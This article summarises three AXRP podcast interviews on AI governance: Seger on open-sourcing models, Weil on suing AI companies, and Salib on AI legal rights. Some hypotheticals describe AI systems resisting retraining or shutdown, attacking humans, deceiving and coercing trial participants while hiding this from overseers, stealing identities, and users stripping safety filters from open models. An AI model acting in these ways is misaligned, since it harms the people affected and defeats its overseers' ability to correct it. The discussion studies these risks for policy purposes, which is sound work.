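# Daniel Filan's AXRP interviews on AI governance, law and rights

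## How did a technical podcast come to cover governance, and what did Elizabeth Seger say about open-sourcing AI?

AXRP, short for the AI X-risk Research Podcast, is a series of long interviews that Daniel Filan conducts with researchers who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence. Filan launched it in December 2020 as a PhD candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, according to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021). He writes on the podcast's website that its purpose is to discuss how research might reduce existential risk ("x-risk") from AI, meaning the risk of a catastrophe "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential", such as human extinction.

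Most of the early guests worked on technical alignment, the problem of building AI systems whose goals match what their developers or users intend. A system whose goals differ is called misaligned. Much of this work consists of mathematics and experiments on neural networks. A network's behavior depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run and change the network, so much of AI governance concerns who gets a copy.

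Episodes 1 to 25 were mostly technical, with a few on forecasting. Episode 26, with Elizabeth Seger in November 2023, was the first with "governance" in its title. Of the 32 episodes numbered 26 to 49 (nine share the number 38), five concern governance, law, rights or coups: Seger's, Gabriel Weil's on suing AI companies (28), Peter Salib's on AI rights (44), Tom Davidson's on AI-enabled coups (46) and Guive Assadi's on AI property rights (48). One or two others, such as an interview about the Future of Life Institute, border on policy. Most episodes are still about technical research. Episode 50, released in August 2026, is about AI 2027, a forecast of how superhuman AI might arrive.

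In AXRP's *New podcast The Filan Cabinet* (2022), Filan described AXRP's guests as researchers who study and reduce AI existential risk, which didn't exclude lawyers or philosophers, and set up a second podcast for conversations about anything else. Politics came up on the second podcast first, in interviews with a congressional candidate in 2022 and an advocate of pausing AI development in September 2023. Two months later, when ChatGPT was about a year old, Filan introduced Seger on AXRP by saying that the year's events had raised important questions about governance. Filan also told Seger that the podcast had "mostly focused on technical AI alignment research".

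### Four meanings of "democratizing AI"

Seger had trained as a philosopher of science at Cambridge and worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford. The first of the two papers she discussed grew out of irritation with AI companies that kept announcing they were "democratizing AI". She told Filan that some of them seemed to mean little more than that everyone should use their product. Others treated open-sourcing a model, which means publishing its weights so that anyone can run and change it, as all that democratization required.

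Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, separated four things the phrase can mean:

- Democratizing use means making AI easier for many people to use, for instance through lower prices or simpler interfaces.
- Democratizing development means letting more people help to design and build it. More than 1,000 volunteers built the language model BLOOM in this way over the course of a year, and it works in 46 languages.
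- Democratizing profits means spreading the money. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, a company would bind itself to give away part of its profits in any year when they exceeded some large share of world output, such as 1 percent.
- Democratizing governance means giving more people influence over decisions about AI, through legislation, public hearings or assemblies whose members the organizers choose by lot.

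Open-sourcing is a small part of this scheme because it is only one way of sharing models, and sharing models is only one way of democratizing development.

The first three meanings all amount to wider access, which can do harm. Drug-discovery software helps a fairly small group of pharmaceutical researchers, but people can also use it to find new toxins. If the public understood this, it might well decide to restrict the software, as governments already restrict some medicines. Democratic governance would then limit democratic use and development. In such a conflict, Seger and her colleagues put governance first, because they think wider access is worth having only where it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They suggest that companies say "broad accessibility" when they simply mean "available to everyone".

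Filan began by asking why anyone should worry about democratizing AI when nobody worries much about democratizing dehumidifiers or water bottles. Seger answered that AI may change lives across the whole world and may bring a few companies unprecedented profits. Filan then suggested a link between the categories. ChatGPT let millions of people try a language model and learn roughly what such systems can do, and people who know a technology have a better idea of what they want governments to do about it. Seger agreed, but thought the categories tend to conflict when a democratic decision restricts access.

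Filan then objected that "democratization" often suggests equality more than voting, and that the two can conflict, since a majority can vote away a minority's rights. He asked why democratic decision-making should be the source of whatever is good in the other three kinds of democratization. Seger still held that access is not good in itself, but she softened the rest of her position. She said that how good a decision is depends on how well it serves the people it affects, and that there are many ways to find that out. When pressed, she agreed that democratic governance is not inherently good either. This makes the paper's ranking weaker than it looks. On this view, governance comes first because it is often a decent way to learn what people need, and the ranking offers little guidance where it is a poor or very expensive way.

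Filan also asked her about the criticisms in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023) by the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. As Filan summarized them, the organizations that use AI impose things on people, not the AI itself, so the organizations are what need democratic control. If police use of facial recognition is worrying, the remedy is a police force that answers to the public. The paper also argues that the relevant institutions are mostly democratic already, and that a second layer of democratic bodies would be costly and might produce conflicting decisions.

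Seger accepted most of this. She said participatory processes are expensive, and some questions, such as how to benchmark a dangerous system, are hard even for experts. She would use such processes only for questions like how much risk is acceptable or what values AI should follow. She thought the disagreement on the main point was largely about words, since deciding how the police may use AI is already a question of AI governance.

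That reply works well for the police, who answer to elected governments. Himmelreich's argument has less clear implications for a private company deciding whether to release a powerful model, because voters don't choose the company's managers. Seger and colleagues worried about this sort of decision. As an example of what a single unchecked actor can do, they cited BP, whose cost-cutting they blamed for much of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

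### The case against releasing some models

Seger's second paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), is a much longer report on that kind of decision. She and her colleagues set licensing aside and counted a model as open-source if the public can freely download at least its weights and its architecture, the code that defines its structure. They think open-sourcing has been a large net benefit for most software and most AI so far, but they make an exception for general-purpose models that perform a broad range of mental tasks about as well as people or better, once such models could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or bring down critical infrastructure.

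A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers usually gives customers access through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers. The developer can then filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. It can no longer do any of this once it publishes the weights. Users can remove the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting one line of code. People with roughly a graduate course's worth of machine learning knowledge can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, to restore abilities that the developer removed.

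Misuse also does not require a large budget. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, but that using it to answer a 750-word prompt cost between 0.2 and 6 cents. If something goes wrong, the developer cannot recall the copies.

Supporters of openness have a good reply, which is that publication helps defenders as well as attackers. Researchers call the relative ease of attack and defense the offense-defense balance. Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Seger and colleagues list what tips it:

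- whether attackers or defenders would have obtained the knowledge anyway
- how well each side can put it to use
- how many extra people would join the search for solutions
- whether good solutions exist
- how hard it is to spread them

Disclosing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders more than attackers. Attackers would probably have found the flaw anyway, programmers can usually fix it completely, and automatic updates deliver the fix to users.

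Seger told Filan that flaws in large AI models are still easy to find but much harder to fix. Developers poorly understand how the models work inside, so they may not be able to locate the cause of a failure, and randomness in a language model's answers makes it difficult to rule out every bad one. Even a good fix reaches only the copies whose owners install it. They may prefer not to, because a safety update often removes something the model could do, whereas an ordinary software update tends to improve the product. Seger's report gives the example of people who want to make nude art with an image generator. Seger did not know whether owners of AI models actually update less often, and the report calls its conclusion about the balance tentative.

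Filan offered KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go very well, as a test case. Some of his colleagues had found that they could use little compute to train much weaker programs to beat it by playing in ways that led it to make mistakes. KataGo's developers read the research and tried to patch the weakness. The researchers then tested the patches and published the results, and the two groups had repeated this process several times.

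Seger took the story as an example of what open development does well, but thought the same process would get harder with bigger and more complex systems. Filan pointed out that KataGo's users wanted the patched version because the flaw made the program worse at Go, so the perverse incentive Seger had described was absent. He also said that the attackers had not strictly needed the weights, only the ability to query the program a great many times. If so, researchers can find serious flaws without open weights, and a developer that hides its weights behind an API is less safe from attackers than it might suppose, unless perhaps it limits the number of queries.

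Seger thought the point about queries showed that outsiders can do a good deal of safety research without the weights. Filan added that having the program on one's own computer still made the work far more practical. The case is relevant to how easily people can repair a flaw but much less relevant to misuse, because nobody gets hurt when a Go program loses.

Filan also raised the offense-defense balance in a second sense. He suggested that open AI might let more people cause harm but also let more people deal with it, so that one person could use AI to design a pathogen and another could use it to design the cure. Seger disliked the arms race this implied and thought it better to prevent the harm. Filan then asked whether defenders could use open AI for prevention, by scanning wastewater for new pathogens or watching for people who try to build weapons. Seger liked the wastewater idea. On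 watching people, she said that a company running a model behind an API can already see how customers use it. Filan thought this was a good reply, but it does depend on trusting the company that does the watching.

### Too dangerous to share, or too dangerous to build?

Filan asked whether a model too dangerous for many people to have might also be too dangerous for anyone to have. He also asked how wide a range of models, if any, a company should build while keeping the weights private.

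Seger called this a genuine point and said the report's many authors probably disagreed about it. She did not think it realistic to expect the world to agree on a pause before the dangerous models arrived. She compared the situation to nuclear weapons, which humanity built, probably unwisely, and then had to live with. Given that somebody will build such models, she argued, it is much easier to keep people safe if the most dangerous ones do not spread.

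This explains why one would want a fallback plan but doesn't quite establish whether the zone exists. That seems to depend on where the danger comes from. If the worry is that a small fraction of users will be malicious, the number of people with access matters a great deal, and a model could be safe enough for a careful company to run but not for the public to download. If the worry is a misaligned system acting on its own, restricting access to the weights helps much less. Filan made the related point that people who cannot control their AI systems probably cannot solve the problems those systems create. Restriction also leaves a powerful tool with the few who hold the weights, a danger Filan discussed with Tom Davidson in 2025.

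### Getting the benefits another way

Most of the report is about what people want from open-sourcing and how else they might get it. Structured access means letting chosen people use or study a model in limited ways without giving them its weights. An API is the simplest form. A research API would let trusted outsiders do more, such as fine-tuning the model under supervision. Gated download goes further and gives selected groups the weights.

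In a staged release, the developer releases a small version of a model behind an API, studies how people use and abuse it, and only then releases a larger one. Seger thought developers could learn from this process whether a model is ready for open release. If they have to add new safety filters at every stage, it is not ready, because users would immediately remove those filters.

All of these have weaknesses. Gated download works only if nobody leaks the weights. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to selected researchers, but as Seger and colleagues had noted in the earlier paper, the weights were circulating publicly within about a week. Someone must also decide which researchers get access, and a company may prefer researchers friendly to it. Seger proposed that a body with members from several sectors decide, much as funding bodies award research grants.

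Outside testing through an API has a mixed record so far. OpenAI offered the public $20,000 in prizes for finding problems in ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, but Seger and colleagues report that these seemed to reveal little that its internal testers didn't already know.

Filan asked how much of the benefit of open-sourcing would survive. For safety research, Seger guessed that the vast majority would, since work on the largest models needs computing power that few outsiders have anyway. She thought open weights mattered most for outside evaluation of a model and less for advancing AI's capabilities, again because of the cost of computing. Filan had already questioned one of the assumptions behind these guesses. Seger had said that interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a neural network, were still struggling with small models and so had little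 need of the biggest. Filan replied that some of this research examines how large models differ from small ones, and that researchers plainly value having the weights. There was some middle ground, since colleagues had told Filan that even a few of a closed model's internal values would be useful to them.

Filan also asked why the report covered alternatives to open release rather than ways to make it safer. A developer could build in a watermark that identifies the model's output as artificial, or a hidden backdoor that lets the developer shut the model down. Seger answered that this is technically harder. If a single line of code adds the watermark, a user can delete the line. A developer might instead train an image model only on watermarked pictures, so that removing the mark would require expensive retraining.

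Filan, who knew this literature better, doubted that watermarks would work even so. A single capable model without a watermark can paraphrase the text produced by all the others, and any governance scheme should survive a few people breaking the rules. Backdoors that are extremely hard to detect do exist, at least in small networks, but it is not obvious how to use one to prevent harm, and a very capable AI might break into the computer where the developer keeps the key. Seger thought the closest practical option to safer open-sourcing was to do it slowly, through staged release.

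### Since 2023

Seger has since moved to Demos, a cross-party think tank in London, where she directs digital policy, according to GovAI's page *Elizabeth Seger*. She has kept writing and speaking about the democratization of AI, including in an interview with Wendell Wallach for the Carnegie Council.

In 2023 Seger told Filan that no existing system could do harm on the scale she feared, though she expected systems that could before long. In workshops with both firm supporters of open-sourcing and people who wanted to halt AI altogether, she had found that every group could agree on one point, that there might someday be a model too dangerous to release openly.

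Anthropic made a decision of this kind in April 2026 when, citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. This was structured access much as Seger had described it, with defenders getting access first. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use but did not release its weights. Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model.

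Such a restriction protects people only until somebody else publishes the weights of a comparable model. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed ones by some months. A company that withholds its weights therefore gives defenders perhaps a few months to fix what they can. For longer protection, the developers of open models would have to accept a similar limit when their models reach the same level.

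## Can lawsuits make AI companies pay for catastrophes that have not happened?

A company that keeps its weights private still has to decide how much risk to take with its own models, and it gets the profit while other people bear most of the danger. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, wants to use lawsuits to change that incentive. Under his proposal, a company whose AI system caused a modest accident would also pay for the much larger disaster it had risked. Filan interviewed Weil about the idea in April 2024, in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*.

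Weil came to AI from climate law, where he had argued for a carbon tax. He had known about AI risk for over a decade through the rationalist and effective altruist communities but had thought of it as a technical problem. In the summer of 2023 he joined a fellowship that brought mostly social scientists and philosophers into AI safety research, and he was the only lawyer there. He also taught tort law, under which injured people can sue for civil wrongs other than breach of contract, such as careless driving and medical malpractice.

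### Charging for the near miss

If drivers must pay for the injuries they cause, they have a reason to drive carefully and to skip trips that aren't worth the risk. Weil wants AI companies to face the same incentive. When an AI system injures someone who neither made nor bought it, its price doesn't reflect that injury. Economists call this an externality. Making the company pay for the harm would put the cost on the people who decide how much care to take.

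Liability works only if someone can collect the money. Nobody can sue after human extinction, and a lesser disaster might still leave no working courts. Even with working courts, an accident that killed a million people would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Weil calls such dangers uninsurable risks and argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the paper he discussed with Filan, that they account for most of the expected harm from AI. He wrote in an essay for Noema that once a disaster is big enough to ruin the company, the company has no financial reason to care whether it gets any bigger.

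Weil proposes making companies pay earlier, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of the sum that compensates the plaintiff. Suppose a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them without telling its human overseers. Some participants fall ill and sue. The system was plainly misaligned, and the company was lucky that this caused nothing worse. Because the company could not have been confident of that luck when it deployed the system, Weil would have the court charge it for the expected harm from the worse outcomes, meaning their probability multiplied by their size.

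Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's award:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the total expected harm for which nobody could ever collect, as a reasonable company would have estimated it when it trained or deployed the system.
- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
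- CT is the total expected harm for which people could collect, so CP / CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2.
- EA is the average of that elasticity over all the harms for which people could collect.

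Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, works through the drug trial example with numbers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average damage of $1 trillion, so N is $2 billion. If the injuries are all alike, each participant receives $100,000 for their own harm plus a hundredth of N, which is $20 million.

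The formula is meant to discourage cosmetic repairs. Suppose tests suggest that a new model is misaligned. The company could cheaply train away the particular failure that the tests found, or wait months for better tools. The first option lowers CT but leaves N unchanged, so the company would still owe all of N, divided among fewer plaintiffs. Weil hopes this would give cautious employees a financial argument to use against impatient colleagues. The argument fails only if the company eliminates every accident that people could sue over while leaving the catastrophic risk in place.

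CT is ambiguous. Weil defines it as expected harm but suggests estimating it from the harm the system actually did, because the company would presumably withdraw the system after the accident. The two differ when the accident was unlikely. If the drug-trial system had only a 1 in 10 chance of causing any accident that led to a lawsuit, and the award would be $2 billion, the company would expect in advance to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. To correct for this, a court would have to award $20 billion.

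N is the hardest number to estimate. Weil suggested that evaluators list the ways a system might cause a catastrophe and estimate, for each, the chance that the system could do it and the chance that it would if it could. Adding up the expected harms gives a minimum for N. Filan wondered whether juries could handle this. Weil expected rival experts to argue over the figures, as they do in other technical cases. He thought random errors would matter little, because companies respond to the average award they expect, though a consistent bias would matter more.

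### Could anyone collect the award?

Weil gave Filan the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing human extinction. He did not convert these odds into dollars, but a rough estimate is possible. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, though Weil says courts tend to use somewhat lower values. At the regulators' figure, the first risk amounts to 100 expected deaths, or $1 billion. The second, with a world population of eight billion, amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or $80 billion. The total is $81 billion, not counting future generations.

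As Weil understands it, the largest insurance policies cover around $10 billion. The award would be eight times that, and the company would have to pay the rest. Google could perhaps do so, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt. The original problem then returns, because a company that would be ruined by the award for a 1 in a million risk has no further financial reason to avoid a 1 in 1,000 risk. On the same figures, the award for a 1 in 8 million chance of extinction would use up the entire $10 billion policy.

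Weil acknowledged that the award would be too large to collect if the chance of catastrophe were as high as 50 percent. Based on the sum involved, this problem seems to start at far lower odds. In his paper, Weil assumed that insurance might cover up to $1 trillion, but he told Filan he would start with a low limit and raise it for any company that proved it could buy more cover.

### Which laws would have to change?

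Today someone injured by an AI system would probably sue for negligence, and would have to prove that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. That is difficult when nobody knows how to make such systems safe. Courts also ask fairly narrow questions about care. If a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth making or required an SUV. Weil expects that courts likewise wouldn't ask whether a company should have built its system at all.

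Products liability has much the same problem. It applies only to commercial sellers, and a plaintiff who objects to a product's design generally has to show that a reasonable alternative would have prevented the injury. Liability is truly strict only for manufacturing defects. For an AI system, that would mean something like shipping a copy with the wrong weights, which is not the kind of failure Weil worries about.

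Weil would therefore apply strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Courts already apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping wild animals. Weil thinks that training and deploying AI systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable goals fits the existing test, so courts could treat it as abnormally dangerous without changing the doctrine. He called this a relatively modest request but doubted that judges would grant it unless they took AI risk more seriously.

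Weil also wanted two fairly small changes that need legislation. The first would make damages include the value of a life to the person who lost it. In almost every state, the family of someone killed can sue for what they lost, and the estate can sue for medical bills and suffering before death, but nobody can sue for the lost life itself. Taken literally, this means the damages for a quick and painless human extinction are zero, though Weil didn't expect any court to be that literal. The second change would require insurance, with the amount rising as a system's dangerous capabilities increase.

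Punitive damages are the hardest part. Courts award them only for malice or recklessness, which Weil compared to really bad negligence. Judges also cite constitutional due process to limit how far punitive damages can exceed compensation, and in the drug-trial example the ratio is 200 to 1. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), a summary of his paper, Weil notes that there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. He adds that courts could not easily confine such awards to AI.

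Polinsky and Shavell, two well-known scholars of law and economics, argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes paying. If only one victim in ten sues, for example, that victim should collect ten times the harm. The argument doesn't require malice. Filan found it intuitive and was nervous that courts still hadn't adopted it. Weil said Filan was right to be nervous, since courts that hadn't followed two much more prestigious scholars were unlikely to follow Weil. Many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, so punishing a company that was merely careless, or not even careless, seems wrong to them.

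A legislature could abolish the malice requirement by statute, but this part of the proposal, which deals with catastrophes, is the least likely to become law. Filan suggested that hostility to big business might help, but Weil had been talking to state legislators and found many of them afraid to oppose the technology lobby. Weil also admitted that statutes making it easier to sue "almost never happen". What politicians call tort reform nearly always makes it harder. He hoped that AI would at some point alarm people enough to consider bans, and that making companies pay for the risks they take would then look moderate.

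### Rules, formulas and taxes

Filan compared the proposal with the more usual plan, in which experts work out how dangerous AI systems are and the government writes safety rules for companies to follow. Weil replied that liability does not require the government to know what those rules should be, because it leaves the companies, which have most of the expertise, to work that out. Filan added that rules are written early, when people know little, whereas a lawsuit comes after an accident has revealed something about the danger. Weil would accept rules as well if the law explicitly preserved the right to sue. He also thought that a licensing agency could specify how much insurance a company needs instead of simply approving or rejecting its model.

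An earlier proposal by the economist Robin Hanson gives juries less freedom. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson considers "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly and escapes its owners' control. He expects many near misses for every such disaster and proposes damages of D = (M + H) × F^N. H is the harm to the victims, and M and F are numbers that policymakers choose, with M above 0 and F above 1. N here is simply a count of how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

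- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from others

If F is 2, a company would pay 256 times as much for an accident that met all eight conditions as for one that met none. Hanson would also use strict liability and require insurance.

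Weil thought the formula was arbitrary because it gives every condition equal weight and treats matters of degree as yes-or-no questions. Filan proposed a compromise in which experts would spend a year designing a simple rule that approximates Weil's own formula, giving up some accuracy to make awards predictable. Weil liked this and said a legislature could enact such a rule, but he didn't think anyone yet knew how to design a good one.

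Filan then asked about taxing risky models, much as a carbon tax charges for emissions. Weil, the former carbon tax advocate, said the two problems are opposites. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a carbon tax is easy to set, but no victim can trace a flood to a particular car. It is usually possible to identify who caused an AI accident, but a tax is hard to set because two models of equal size may carry very different risks, and a tax on size would charge careful and careless developers the same amount.

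### Companies that see no danger, and disasters that give no warning

The proposal assumes that companies roughly understand the risks and take too many because the harm would fall on others. Filan doubted this, because some developers don't believe that AI could cause a catastrophe, so the threat of paying for one won't deter them. Weil agreed, and gave the example of Yann LeCun, then at Meta. This is why Weil wants compulsory insurance. The developer would have to convince an insurer to cover it, and an insurer's business depends on not underestimating risks.

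Filan replied that insurers might not know what to look for either. Weil answered that regulators would need to know even more, since they must judge how large the risk is and what to do about it. That is a reasonable argument for liability over regulation, but it doesn't show that anyone would sell the insurance. If insurers refused to cover risks they couldn't estimate, the requirement would effectively ban every developer that couldn't afford to insure itself.

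Filan also worried that systems that either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it would produce no near misses, and therefore no lawsuits. Weil thought some accidents were likely even with quite capable systems. A system might care only about finishing its drug trial and not mind getting caught afterwards, or it might try to seize control too early and fail. He added that for the threat of lawsuits to work, companies only need to expect such cases. But he conceded that if near misses were rare, liability would deter too little and other policies would be necessary. When a reader of his summary raised the same worry, Weil replied that he wasn't sure any politically realistic policy would do much about those risks.

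### Centerpiece or supplement?

A month after the interview, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) argued in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, that tort law has an "important, albeit subsidiary, role". They thought it could fill gaps until proper regulation arrived and then support it. But they argued that victims may struggle to prove which system harmed them and that cases can take years. A company also can't pay more than it has. They were also concerned that the developers most eager to release a model may be those who most underestimate its dangers. Insurance might not solve this, because insurers could find such uncertain and unprecedented risks impossible to cover.

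Weil replied on the same site in August 2024 that punitive damages for near misses were designed for exactly the harms that exceed a company's wealth. Legislatures could avoid years of waiting for cases by announcing the liability rules in advance. Van der Merwe and colleagues had mentioned the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as an example of how statutes can change tort law. The act caps the liability of nuclear power companies and requires them to buy insurance up to the cap. Weil argued that it would be a bad model for AI. Regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, so the public can reasonably bear the remaining risk, but nobody can yet write equivalent rules for AI.

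Weil accepted that liability does little about election interference, or about developers in countries that won't enforce American judgments, and that it would be less effective if governments took over the AI companies. It also doesn't cover some effects of publishing a model's weights. If Meta's open model helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI responded by rushing out an unsafe system, no court would hold Meta responsible. Weil thought this might justify regulating open models directly.

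One of his opponents, Ramakrishnan, has since gone further, arguing in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that strict liability can make companies less careful when a disaster would bankrupt them anyway. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The more profitable release carries a 1 percent chance of $5 trillion in damage, and the other a 1 percent chance of $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, extra care at least improves its chances of persuading a jury that it behaved reasonably.

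Weil's full proposal addresses Ramakrishnan's objection through punitive damages. After a near miss, the expected harm would be $10 billion for the first release and $50 billion for the second, so the developer would have a reason to choose the safer one if it could pay. The objection still applies if legislatures adopt strict liability alone.

Ramakrishnan also denies that negligence is as narrow as Weil claims. Courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks they could treat the release of a dangerous model the same way. He also worries, more broadly, that any liability gives companies a reason not to investigate their own risks, since the findings may help plaintiffs. In September 2024 he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that it might be too early for detailed regulation and that the law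 should build on torts instead. He now says that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that regulation is urgent.

### The bills so far

Weil has continued to work on the proposal with legislators. By February 2026, he was also a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, and his framework still combined strict liability, compulsory insurance and punitive damages (Harvard College, 2026).

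Weil helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which covers a smaller problem. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence, so the user is not at fault, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution the developer neglected. Under the bill, they could recover from the developer by showing that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the system intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. This resembles the strict liability half of Weil's plan. His account of the bill doesn't mention any charge for disasters that didn't happen.

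When Weil wrote, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on many state AI laws. He said it would replace the states' early efforts with no accountability at all. The Senate removed the moratorium from the budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Others want to reduce liability in exchange for safety commitments. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse of the models if they volunteer for certification by government-supervised private bodies.

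State and federal legislatures have begun to pass AI liability statutes, but Ramakrishnan says these mostly concern harms such as suicides that chatbots allegedly encouraged. California and New York have so far addressed catastrophic risks through regulation, requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety precautions.

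## Would legal rights for AI systems make humans safer?

Weil's plan applies liability to the company that makes an AI system, so it depends on the company being able to control what the system does. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, welcome liability rules of this kind but expect them to fail once AI systems can operate without human oversight. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), they propose giving such systems the private law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue, which corporations already have. Filan interviewed Salib in AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* in June 2025, a year before the final version of the paper appeared.

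The argument concerns human safety, so it doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer. It applies to systems that meet three conditions:

- The system is misaligned, at least partly.
- It reasons strategically, which means that it predicts what others will do and plans accordingly.
- It is moderately powerful, with some chance of escaping human control but a real risk of losing a fight.

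A program that only plays Go doesn't qualify, and neither does a system so powerful that people can't harm or benefit it.

### Why each side would attack

Under current law an AI system is its owner's property. If a system does what its company wants 70 percent of the time, the company would prefer one that does so 80 percent of the time, so it will retrain or replace the system. Either step would defeat the system's goals, which gives the system a reason to resist. If it resisted, the police and the courts would side with the owner. Each side therefore has a reason to attack the other so severely that it can't retaliate.

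Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two players and two moves. A human "attack" includes shutting the system down, retraining it or controlling it completely.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking gets the AI more in both cases, and the same is true for humans, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

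Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only with certain payoffs. Suppose the right makes humans exploit the AI less harshly, so that humans get 3,500 and an obedient AI gets 1,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting for 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone for 3,000. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999 in total, no division can give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans also lose whatever this kind of right gives the AI, so the AI would expect them to take it back.

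### Why trade might work where a treaty would not

The two sides can't simply sign a peace treaty, because if the AI broke it by overthrowing humanity, no court would be left to enforce it. Weil found the same problem with suing over extinction. But if either side cheated on a small commercial contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes, the courts would still be there to enforce it.

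In the paper's model of a single sale, each side gets 1 if they don't trade and 3 if both keep their word. Without a contract, a cheater gets 5 and the victim gets 0, so neither side dares to trade. An enforceable contract reduces the cheater's payoff to 2, after damages and legal costs, so keeping one's word becomes the better choice.

A successful attack yields 5,000 and a single trade yields each side only 3, but an attack ends the game, while trade can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have won by attacking.

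This calculation treats a trade in the distant future as worth the same as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that understates the problem. If each trade is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, the total approaches a limit. With the paper's numbers, that limit is above 5,000 only if the value falls by less than 0.06 percent per trade. The players can therefore discount the future by about 20 percent a year if they trade daily, but by less than 1 percent if they trade monthly. The numbers are only illustrative, but peace depends on trade being frequent and valuable compared with what an attacker could seize.

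Repeated trade also doesn't make peace the only stable outcome. A player who expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, so peace requires each side to believe that the other expects it to last. Salib and Goldstein think law can help by giving everyone the same expectations. They also cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomized trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But those groups have broadly similar abilities, which may not be true of AI systems and humans.

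### Reputation, and a war that everyone can see coming

Filan wondered whether reputation could substitute for contracts, since most purchases are too small to justify a lawsuit and customers who are cheated soon complain online. Salib agreed that reputation matters a lot but thought it works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that large deals between strangers need stronger guarantees. He also pointed out that if a future OpenAI model built up savings in a digital wallet, OpenAI's chief executive could legally take all of it, and that Apple could hardly do business under those conditions.

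Filan also worried about a war that both sides could foresee. AI systems are easier to improve than people, so everyone might expect them to become strong enough to take whatever they want. Humans would then have a reason to attack before that happened, the AIs would have a reason to attack before the humans did, and this reasoning would repeat until both sides had a reason to attack now. Trade might make things worse if an AI used the computing power it bought to get better at fighting.

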